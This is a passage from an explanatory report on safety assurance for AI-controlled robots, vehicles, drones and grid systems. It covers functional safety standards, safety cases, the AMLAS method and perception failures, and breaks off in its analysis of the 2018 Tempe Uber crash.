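# Autonomous AI control of robots, weapons and power grids: where safety assurance falls short

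## What does it mean for AI to control a machine, and what is an assurance gap?

Autonomous AI control means using artificial intelligence to run a physical machine without a person giving each command. "AI" here means software that gets its behaviour mainly from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. The software reads the sensors, works out what is happening, picks an action and carries it out through brakes, motors or switches. Driverless taxis do this on public roads, some robots do it in warehouses and shops, and some military drones do it for at least part of a flight. Power grid operators also use AI, but so far mostly for advice.

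Safety assurance means showing with evidence that such a system's risk is acceptable, both before and during its use. Engineers have done this for lifts, aircraft and chemical plants for decades. Their methods are harder to apply to trained software, and in some cases there isn't enough evidence to show that the risk is acceptable.

### The closed loop

A thermostat measures the room's temperature, switches the heating on and measures again, so its next action depends on the result of the last one. Engineers call this cycle a *closed loop*, in which the system senses, decides, acts and senses the result without waiting for a person. A lawn sprinkler on a timer is not a closed loop, because it comes on at six whether or not it has rained. A closed loop doesn't require AI, but engineers use AI when the sensing or deciding is too messy for written rules, as it is on a city street.

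A driverless taxi is travelling at 40 km/h, about 11 metres a second, towards a delivery van stopped at the kerb with its back doors open.

The taxi's cameras, radar and lidar (which times the reflections of laser pulses to measure distance) *sense* the street, producing raw numbers that don't yet identify objects such as a van. The software then *estimates the state* by combining these readings with a map and its results from a moment ago. It computes that a van is stationary 25 metres ahead, a person is half hidden by the van's doors, and the road is dry.

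The *physical state* is the set of facts about the world that matter to the controller, such as where the person actually is and how slippery the road is. The *state estimate* is the controller's computed picture of those facts. If a second person is crouching out of view behind the van, that person is part of the physical state but missing from the estimate.

Next the software *predicts* that the person will probably go on unloading but might step into the lane within two seconds. It scores several possible moves against those predictions and *chooses* to slow to 20 km/h and shift half a metre to the left. Slowing early shortens the stopping distance. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so at a firm 6 metres per second squared the taxi needs about 10 metres from 40 km/h and less than 3 metres from 20. The software then *acts* by sending commands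 to the brakes and steering, which take a moment to respond. It *observes* the result by reading the sensors again, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

Suppose the road is actually wet, and the tyres can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared. An emergency stop from 40 km/h would take more than 15 metres, about five more than the software had computed. The car would stop too late even if every step after the estimate were flawless. The observing step helps to a degree, because when the car slows less than predicted, the software corrects its estimate of grip for the next pass. Whether the correction comes soon enough depends on how far away the person is.

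### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

An AI system *advises* when it gives a forecast, warning or recommendation to a person, who decides whether to act. It *acts under supervision* when its commands reach the machine directly while a person watches and can step in, as in a car that steers itself on a motorway with a driver behind the wheel. It *acts alone* when nobody can stop a given action before it takes effect. The taxi that brakes for the van acts alone, even if staff in an office can see its camera feed, because they could not react in time.

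These degrees apply to particular actions more than to whole machines. A single taxi may brake on its own, request guidance from a remote worker when a street is blocked, and drive to a destination its passenger chose. Calling a system advisory can also mislead. An operator who has ten seconds to decide, no other source of information and a habit of accepting every recommendation delays the system's actions but does little to check them.

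### How far AI closes the loop today

Robots are the sector where AI control is hardest to count, because the main totals do not separate machines by software. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, a year in which factories installed more than 600,000. But its definition covers any automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm with three or more axes, including one that repeats a single weld all day. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that many such machines have none of the autonomy or reasoning of newer AI systems. IFR's figure for professional service robots, almost 250,000 shipped in 2025 and 117,000 of them for transport and logistics, is probably closer to a count of AI-controlled robots, though it does not separate machines by software either. The new element is the vision-language-action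 (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. In 2025 Perlo and colleagues judged that developers were only slowly pairing the latest models with hardware good enough to use them.

Humanoid robots get the most attention, but published shipment counts conflict. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports just over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) relays a Chinese industry report of more than 40,000 from China alone in the same six months. Both cannot be right unless they count different things. Shipment counts also don't show how many robots are put to work. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company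 LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that at most a few thousand were working and most of the rest went into entertainment.

Some robots do act with little or no human help. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that the Chinese company Galbot runs humanoid robots in shops, warehouses and pharmaceutical operations, including autonomous stores open around the clock. The news aggregator HumanoidMegaHub reports a 62-billion-parameter Amazon model on 500 working robots in December 2026. This is real use, but it involves hundreds of robots out of millions worldwide.

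On public roads, AI already drives some cars without a human in the control loop. Alphabet's taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix. In September its service reached 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The whole fleet has only about 4,000 cars. The company reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would also require more teleoperators, the staff who help cars from a distance, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. People still support the system,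 but the AI brakes for pedestrians without them.

There is much less public evidence about weapons. Perlo and colleagues write that militaries have already deployed AI-controlled drones with lethal intent, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat as of 2025. This is only a rough guide, because their paper deals mainly with civilian machines and the judgement is more than a year old. The phrase "AI-controlled drone" also covers very different arrangements. A person may pick the target on a video screen and leave only the last few seconds of steering to software, so that the drone still reaches the target if jamming cuts the radio link. A drone that searched an area and picked its own target would control every step, including the one that carries most of the moral and legal weight.

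In grid operation, AI still mostly advises. Grids already have many automatic controls, such as protective relays that open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, but these relays follow settings that engineers calculated. Utilities use trained models to forecast demand and rank maintenance work, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). The Texas operator ERCOT, which manages 90% of the state's electric load, has machine-learning tools that forecast how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists real-time advice to operators, such as when to cut off customers in an emergency, only as a potential use.

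California's grid operator has gone further, using AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps) to review outage requests. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests from power plants to go offline, plus about 200 for transmission lines. A badly timed outage can leave the grid short of power, so analysts check each request, which takes them about 40 hours of combined work for each day of outages. The agents go through the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night, flag anomalies and compare each request with past ones. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision. This account comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, the company that built the system, so its praise should be treated with some caution. Neither the Texas nor the California account describes a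 trained model opening a breaker or setting a generator's output. Even the "control room of the future" that the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, presented at the same 2026 conference keeps a human in the loop and leaves manual control with the operators.

### Hazards, conditions of use and assurance

A *hazard* is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a driverless taxi moving towards a person its software has not detected. Designers try to give every machine a *safe state*, a harmless condition it can enter when something fails. For the taxi, that usually means standing still at the kerb, though standing still in a fast lane can be dangerous. Some systems have no obvious safe state. A drone falls if its motors stop in flight, and switching off a power grid would cut electricity to hospitals and traffic lights.

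No machine is safe everywhere, so its makers declare an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend it to work, such as places, weather, speeds and loads. A narrow domain makes the rest of the safety work easier. MLex reports from a 2026 summit in Singapore that Zhao Yuli, Galbot's chief strategy officer, expects semi-structured industrial sites to be the first big market for the company's robots because conditions there are easier to control.

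*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it encounters in use. For example, a robot trained in a simulator encounters real friction, and a forecasting model trained on last year's electricity demand encounters this year's new batteries and data centres. ERCOT warns that its models need continuous tuning because the grid keeps changing, sometimes very fast. Declaring a domain does not prevent such shifts. Even well inside its approved area, a self-driving taxi can encounter a carnival float unlike anything in its training data.

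*Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A machine without assurance may be safe, but nobody yet has good enough grounds to say so. Engineers usually set out the argument in a document called a safety case, and many industrial standards grade how reliable each protective function has to be. Participants at the Singapore summit leaned towards testing and monitoring a machine throughout its working life instead of certifying it once at the start, partly because software updates keep changing it.

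An *assurance gap* is a claim that safe operation depends on but that lacks adequate evidence, or an accepted way to get it. For example, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. It uses crash reports that a federal regulator requires, and it publishes the list so that others can check its work. This is strong evidence about safety on surface streets, but the human benchmark leaves out freeways. A claim that the cars are safer than people at freeway speed would be an assurance gap unless other evidence supported it, even if it were true.

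An assurance gap differs from a hazard and from a *defect*, which is a known fault. If a robot carries crates through a warehouse, the possibility that it will run into a worker who steps out of an aisle is a hazard, even if the robot works exactly as designed. If engineers discover that its brakes respond half a second late when the battery is low, they have found a defect, which they can repair. If nobody has measured how often its vision software fails to detect a kneeling worker, there is an assurance gap, even though the software may turn out to be excellent at this. Repairing the brakes would not close the gap. Measuring the software's failure rate may show how much protection the workers need, but it would not remove the hazard.

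An undiscovered fault is hard to classify under these terms. ERCOT found that most pricing errors in its real-time market came from wrong input data, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Until someone notices such a fault, there is no known defect to repair, but a check that would have found it is missing. Wilden quotes an expert who thinks most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. If so, faults of this kind would be hard to find even after an accident.

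Khuhro's account of the conference gives a good example of a gap that the people closest to the technology know about. An audience member asked how to test for critical grid events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing the model with older methods, validating it separately for each use and region, and keeping a human in the loop as a second line of defence. This is sensible advice, but the panel gave no figure for how often the model misses such events, which the question was about.

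## How does safety assurance for machines differ from assurance for software?

App developers mostly fix problems after release. They test a new version, release it to a small share of users, watch the error reports, patch what breaks and roll back if the trouble is serious. This routine is fast and inexpensive, and it suits products whose faults do limited, reversible harm, such as a shopping site that loses some sales when it goes down for ten minutes.

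Software updates can fail badly even when no physical machinery is involved. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and many stayed down until somebody repaired them by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) cite the crash in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* as a reason to treat the distribution of updates as a risk in its own right.

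Rolling back a machine's software may not undo any of the harm it caused, since restoring last week's version doesn't help a pedestrian whom a self-driving taxi hit this morning. Engineers of dangerous machines therefore try to do most of their safety work before release and accept that this makes every later change slower.

### From a hazard to a line of code

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. It includes a sensor that stops a robot arm when someone opens the gate, but not the fence around the arm. The basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the railway, car and chemical industries have their own versions of it.

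Engineers building a small self-driving cart to carry parts around a factory hall begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the cart could hurt someone, such as running into a worker or dropping its load. For each hazard, they write a safety requirement that describes what has to be true in the hall without specifying the technology. For example, the cart must stop before it touches a person in its path. The scanner, computer and brakes that stop the cart together make up a safety function.

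Next the engineers decide how often that function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508 has four grades for this, the *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The worse the possible injury and the more often people are exposed to it, the higher the level. These are the limits for a function that runs continuously or that the machine needs often:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures for one machine running nonstop |
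|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The numbers seem less excessive for a whole fleet. Suppose 4,000 driverless cars, about as many as Waymo has, ran around the clock with a braking function that only just met SIL 3. They would run for a total of 35 million hours a year and have three or four dangerous failures on average. For functions that a machine rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard instead limits failures per demand, from at most one in ten at SIL 1 to at most one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

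A relay wears out at a rate its maker can measure, but software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions come up. IEC 61508 therefore ties each safety integrity level (SIL) to a set of development methods, which get stricter as the level rises, and treats rigorous development as grounds for trusting the code.

Much of that rigour is *traceability*. Engineers link each safety requirement to a part of the design, to particular lines of code and to the tests that exercise them, and can follow the links in either direction. An assessor who did not build the cart checks the links, and at SIL 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation. Anyone changing a line, even to fix a bug, first works out which requirements the change could affect and then repeats the relevant tests.

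This is slow, but it seems to work where engineers know what to require. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. When a system did cause an accident, they write, the fault lay in the requirements themselves or in the analysis behind them. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor. Its designers had not dealt with the hazard of that sensor failing. Bloomfield and Rushby cite no accident data for their broader claim, so it is best taken as expert testimony based on decades in the field. If they are right, the traditional process was already weakest at deciding what "safe" requires before anyone added machine learning.

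### A small safety case

A *safety case* gathers the results of all this work into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). The offshore oil and railway industries followed after disasters in the late 1980s. Under this approach, the regulator sets the goal and the operator has to show how it will meet that goal.

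*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is true or false, *evidence* is something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A very small safety case for the factory cart, with invented figures, might look like this.

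- **Claim:** In this hall, with loads up to 200 kg, the cart stops before it touches a person in its path.
- **Argument:** The cart never exceeds 1.5 metres per second. Its scanner and brakes take half a second to respond, during which it covers 0.75 metres. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes another 0.75 metres. The cart therefore needs 1.5 metres, and the scanner triggers the brakes at 2.
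- **Evidence:** The scanner's certificate, a test of the speed limiter, and 200 braking tests with a full load on the hall's own floor.

The argument leaves half a metre to spare only if the person stands still. A worker walking towards the cart at 1.6 metres per second would cover 2.4 metres in the 1.5 seconds the cart takes to stop. The cart would hit the worker after about 0.65 seconds, while still moving at about 1.3 metres per second. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an objection a *defeater*. The scanner's certificate and the braking tests are still valid, but the claim no longer follows from them. The engineers could set the scanner to trigger at 4 metres, slow the cart down, or keep people out of the aisle and rewrite the claim to match.

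Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to look deliberately for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an assurance case, because they regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in assurance. Before a case is finished, its authors have to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also keep refuted defeaters on file so that an assessor with the same doubt can see the answer.

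Safety cases have a mixed record. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but concede that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible.

### What a learned component breaks

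A laser scanner can't distinguish a person from an empty box, so the cart stops for both. If the factory replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people, the cart makes fewer unnecessary stops, but the evidence in the safety case no longer applies because it was based on the scanner.

One loss is traceability. Engineers trained the network on labelled pictures instead of writing down what a person looks like. An assessor therefore has nothing to read that connects the requirement to detect a person at 4 metres with the millions of numbers in the network. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft standard from the aviation industry's joint committee on machine learning, describes the same problem. Existing certification assumes that people design software for other people to understand and audit, but nobody can directly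 trace what a network has learned back to the functions that the aircraft needs.

Test results don't easily fill this gap. Suppose the network finds the person in 99.9% of its test pictures. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a *measured* claim like this from the *useful* claim it is meant to support, here that the network will see the worker in the aisle tomorrow. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires a theory of why the tests represent real use, and Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation lacks theories that support this inference with quantifiable confidence.

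Even if the 99.9% figure is accurate, it falls far short of a SIL. If the cart encountered ten people an hour and failed to detect one in a thousand of them, it would fail dangerously once every hundred hours, which is a thousand times too often for SIL 1. The camera captures each person in many frames, but this helps less than it seems to, because a network that misses a kneeling worker in one frame will probably miss the same worker in the next. A second camera running the same network has the same weakness. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. Demonstrating even SIL 2 through testing alone would take millions of failure-free hours.

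The cart can now also hurt someone while every part of it works. If the network mistakes a crouching worker in grey overalls for a sack, neither the camera nor the computer has failed, so a count of broken parts would show nothing wrong. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise because a function isn't good enough for the situation, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a car on a motorway that reads a sign correctly but misjudges where it is. The sign applies only to traffic leaving at the junction, but the car stops abruptly on the main carriageway.

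Under ISO 21448, engineers look for situations in which the system would behave unsafely, improve the system or restrict its use, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Driving more miles and simulating more scenes leaves fewer of these situations undiscovered, but nobody can list the ones that remain, so any estimate of their number depends on assumptions about what the search missed.

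The third problem is updates. In hand-written code, an engineer can often show that a change to the battery display does not affect braking. Retraining a network may change every number in it at once. A version that is better at seeing kneeling workers might be worse at seeing people carrying boxes, and if the factory updates all its carts overnight, they will all have the new weakness. Lee and colleagues add that the owner of an AI system may not control its updates, because another company maintains the underlying model and can change it without notice. They are writing mainly about language models, but the same could happen to a robot whose maker rents its vision-language-action model from a supplier, and the robot's safety case would then describe a model it no longer runs.

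Lee and colleagues also observe that AI developers often resort to arguing that a system is no worse than what it replaces. Waymo makes this kind of argument when it compares its cars with human drivers, who have no SIL either. Its comparison relies on data from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which a company that has just built its first cart doesn't have.

### The case for extending existing methods

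Many safety engineers see these problems as reasons to add to the old methods. Chambers (2025), in slides from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adapts several standard kinds of hazard analysis and applies them to a factory vehicle much like the cart. Analysts listing a system's possible failure modes would include contaminated training data and deliberate attempts to fool the network. Fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of causes, would gain branches for algorithm errors and for failures that tend to happen together. Chambers also wants analysts to verify that protective layers using AI are independent of each other. The slides carry a notice that they don't necessarily reflect HSE policy. The additions should help a team notice hazards it would otherwise miss, but they don't supply the failure rate that a SIL requires.

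Researchers at the University of York developed the most detailed method of this kind, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a network that finds and reads road signs for a driverless car. Developers work through the six stages of AMLAS while they build the network.

1. **Scope.** The team sets out what the network does in the car, where the car will drive and which hazards a wrong reading could contribute to. Missing a stop sign, for example, could send the car into a junction at speed.
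2. **Requirements.** The team translates safety requirements for the car into requirements for the network. "Stop at stop signs" might become a minimum detection rate at 50 metres, with separate figures for rain and for signs half hidden by leaves.
3. **Data.** The pictures do the job that a written specification does elsewhere, so the team states what the training and test sets must contain and shows that they contain it. If nobody photographed signs at dusk, the specification has a hole in it.
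4. **Learning.** The team trains the network and justifies its choice of model and training method.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the network on inputs that it did not see in training.
6. **Deployment.** The team checks that the network still meets the car's safety requirements when it runs on the real car, with the real cameras and the rest of the software.

Each stage comes with a template argument for the team to fill in, and the completed templates form a safety case for the network. After a bad result, the team returns to earlier stages. If the detector misses wet signs, for example, the team may have to tighten the requirement from stage two and collect more pictures of wet signs for stage three.

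AMLAS restores a form of traceability, which runs from the hazard through the data to the tests instead of through lines of code. This helps because an assessor can ask why the data include so few pictures taken at dusk. But a single high-definition frame contains more than 6 million numbers, and Paterson and colleagues accept that no team can collect every possible input. Although AMLAS organises the evidence, assessors must still infer a useful claim from what was measured, which is the step that worries Bloomfield and Rushby.

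AMLAS also deals mainly with networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. Many robots instead learn through *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to this, using the example of a delivery vehicle that finds its way to a goal. The learning and data stages can no longer be cleanly separated, because the reward set in the learning stage influences which situations the vehicle explores and therefore what data it learns from. When the paper appeared, a demonstration on a physical robot was planned but had not yet been done.

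AMLAS covers one component, but safety depends on the whole system. Habli and colleagues therefore place it inside a larger structure, the BIG argument, whose initials stand for balanced, integrated and grounded. The University of York's *The BIG Argument* describes it as combining AMLAS with two of the university's other methods, one for ethics and one for autonomous systems in complex environments. For the factory cart, the ethical part of the case might weigh the camera's safety benefit against the employer's new ability to watch its staff. The system part would cover the brakes, the speed limit and what happens when the camera fails. AMLAS would supply the argument about the network that recognises people. A further part applies only if the machine uses a general-purpose model, one trained without a particular machine in mind.

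In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts* (May 2026), Hawkins and McDermid applied this framework to industrial robots such as self-driving factory vehicles and humanoids. They present assurance as a practical foundation for adopting such robots rather than a barrier to innovation. The framework will probably be harder to apply to humanoids, because many of them rely on general-purpose models, for which Habli and colleagues could point only to preliminary argument templates in 2025.

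All these methods leave a team with a safety case that it must keep up to date. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, cite a survey that found this work largely manual, expensive and prone to error. They propose a safety case that is partly machine-readable. Software would monitor the assumptions behind each claim and reopen the claim if its confidence score dropped below a threshold such as 0.95. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows when radiation passes one limit and halts at a higher one. So far they have built only the part that works before deployment, which regenerates sections of the argument when the results of mathematical checks change. Those checks cover the robot's hand-written rules for moving between modes, so they don't show how to do the same for a neural network.

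### The case for keeping learned components out

The stricter approach is to use the learned component for everything except the safety function. The cart's network could choose routes and recognise boxes, while the laser scanner could still stop the cart. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives this approach some support, since its only mention of AI advises against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

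Bloomfield and Rushby come close to this position without calling for a ban. They warn that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to explain its claims to the public. On the wrong risks, they criticise the safety commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit for concentrating on malicious users of hypothetical future systems, when similar models may soon run inside ordinary products. Weak techniques are the most important problem for machines. Developers mostly test AI from the outside, for example by hiring people to provoke failures, and then adjust the model when it misbehaves. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this gives very low confidence, and that relying on the adjusted model to keep itself safe "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

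Bloomfield and Rushby ask for two separate judgements about any critical system: how safe it is, and how sure the assessors are of that. An assessor who is 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours should expect to be wrong about one time in twenty. Adding a second, separately developed network probably makes a system safer, but it increases confidence much less because assessors can't assume that the two networks will fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a *guard*, a simpler component that engineers can verify thoroughly and that checks the learned component's behaviour as it runs.

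A guard of this sort needs a check that is easier than the original task. The cart has one because its laser scanner only has to detect that something is there, although this makes the cart stop needlessly at times. Road signs are harder to check. The obvious way to check whether the network read a sign correctly is to read the sign again, which takes another network. A map of known signs would help until a road crew put up a temporary one. A taxi also has to identify the objects around it, because braking hard for every drifting plastic bag would endanger the traffic behind. The strict rule is therefore practical in a factory aisle, where stopping is safe and causes little disruption. On a city street it would rule out much of what makes a driverless car possible, so engineers who want to build one have to assure the network itself as well as they can.

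### Standards in December 2026

The international standards bodies have not chosen between these views. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. Technical reports are only informative, so a company cannot comply with one. The follow-up, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. Its first part covers both arrangements and is for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

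Carmakers have had guidance on AI safety for longer. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO issues when an industry needs one quickly. ISO has to review it within three years and eventually turn it into a full standard or withdraw it.

Aviation has been the most cautious. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, set up their joint committee in 2019 and planned to publish the standard in June 2026. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

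The 2025 draft is a compromise between the two views. It allows learned components in aircraft only if they were trained on labelled examples and stopped learning before flight. Aviation grades functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, and the draft allows learned components only in functions graded C or lower. A failure at C might injure people but should not kill them. The draft does not cover security or human factors.

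The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Paterson and colleagues at York hold that safety and performance are different claims, because the same error rate can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. The two views may be closer than they sound, since the committee derives its thresholds from an analysis of what each failure would do to the aircraft. But if that analysis overlooks a hazard, a network can meet every threshold and still be unsafe, much as MCAS followed its specification and was still unsafe. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a later edition, and it doesn't expect to finish even its study of what the standard lacks for that purpose until June 2027.

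## How do AI controllers misread the physical world?

Errors can enter a controller's state estimate at several points in the control loop, and the right fix depends on where they enter. For example, a better camera won't correct an out-of-date map.

### Where errors enter the loop

One error the driverless taxi could make as it approaches the delivery van with open back doors is a *false measurement*. If the road is wet, some of the lidar's laser pulses bounce off spray, and the lidar registers a surface five metres ahead where there are only droplets. Dirt on a lens or a jammed satellite signal can also cause false measurements. Software can average out random noise, but a constant offset is harder to detect because the readings are still consistent with one another.

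The software may also *misinterpret* accurate sensor data. Suppose the lidar correctly measures the distance to every visible point on the person behind the van's doors, but the software groups those points with the van. The taxi then detects a slightly odd-shaped van and no person. US Patriot missile batteries misinterpreted their data in 2003, when they classified friendly aircraft as incoming missiles.

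In other cases, the software perceives the present correctly but gets an object's history or forecast wrong. To compute speed and direction, it needs at least two positions of the same object and the time between them, so it has to match what it detects now to what it detected a moment ago. If it fails to make that match, it can locate a person but can't detect that she is walking. Even with a perfect track, the software bases its forecast on what such objects usually do, so the forecast can be wrong when a person does something else.

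The software also relies on *records of the plant* (the engineers' term for the physical system under control and its surroundings). These include a taxi's lane map, the length of the tool a robot arm is holding, and the list of lines in service on a power grid. If a road crew has just closed the taxi's lane, the map may still show it as open. An intruder in a grid's control system could also falsify such records.

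Finally, an *action may not have the effect* the software assumed, as when the taxi brakes on a wet road. A robot might close its gripper and record a box as held after it has slipped out. Measuring the result helps only if a sensor covers the part that matters. A controller that records a command as carried out without checking is running open-loop at that step.

### Why confidence gives little warning

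Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each answer, such as 94% for "vehicle". The way this score is computed doesn't guarantee that it will be lower when the answer is wrong.

A typical classifier gives each category a score *s*, then calculates its confidence in that category by dividing e^*s* by the sum of e^*s* over all categories. If an object scores 4 for vehicle, 1 for bicycle and 0 for pedestrian, the confidence in "vehicle" is 94%. A strange object that matches every category badly might score −6, −9 and −10. The gaps between the scores are the same, so the confidence in "vehicle" is still 94%, because the formula only compares the categories with one another and doesn't measure how well the object fits any of them.

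Position estimates have a similar weakness, because software computes their uncertainty from the errors its designers expected. If single lidar readings scatter by 10 centimetres, the average of 100 independent readings scatters by only 1 centimetre. But if someone knocks the lidar's mounting so that every reading is half a metre off, the average is also half a metre off, and the software still reports an uncertainty of 1 centimetre.

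Each of these figures also covers only one step. A well-founded 99% for "bicycle" says nothing about whether the bicycle will turn.

Developers can add a component that detects unfamiliar conditions, but if that component is a neural network, it has the same problem. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, leave such networks out of their method because each would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain. They instead use a fixed formula that treats each recorded operating condition (say, a combination of altitude and speed) as an anchor point. The formula gives a new condition a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the condition lies to the anchors. Any condition that scores below a threshold counts as outside the domain.

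The same data always produce the same boundary, which should make an assessor's work easier. But the score reflects only the quantities someone chose to record, and Christensen and colleagues accept that any description of a domain only approximates real conditions. An unusual event can happen at normal speed on an ordinary dry road, as one did in Arizona in 2018.

### Tempe, 2018: a lost tracking history

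At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 72 km/h, or 20 metres a second, with a human operator in the driver's seat. Uber allowed testing at up to that speed, on urban roads and at night, so the car was inside its declared domain. Federal investigators reported what the software computed, moment by moment, in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In the table below, the distance at 3.9 seconds comes from the investigators, and the others are estimates based on the speeds they list.

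| Time before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 108 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 to 52 m | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Standing still |
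| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its type. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions, so it treated the woman as a new object each time. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up a track, it predicted that she would continue along the lane.

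The car's software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet the car had the data to predict her path correctly. Its sensors had been detecting her for 5.6 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves almost 8 metres, more than the width of two traffic lanes. The car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip.

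During a delay of *t* seconds at speed *v*, the car travels *v* × *t* metres before braking starts. At 20 metres a second, that is 2 metres for every tenth of a second. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but a limit on sudden changes in braking meant it took 1.4 seconds to reach that level. The car would have travelled about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 at full braking, so it would have needed about 42 metres to stop once braking began.

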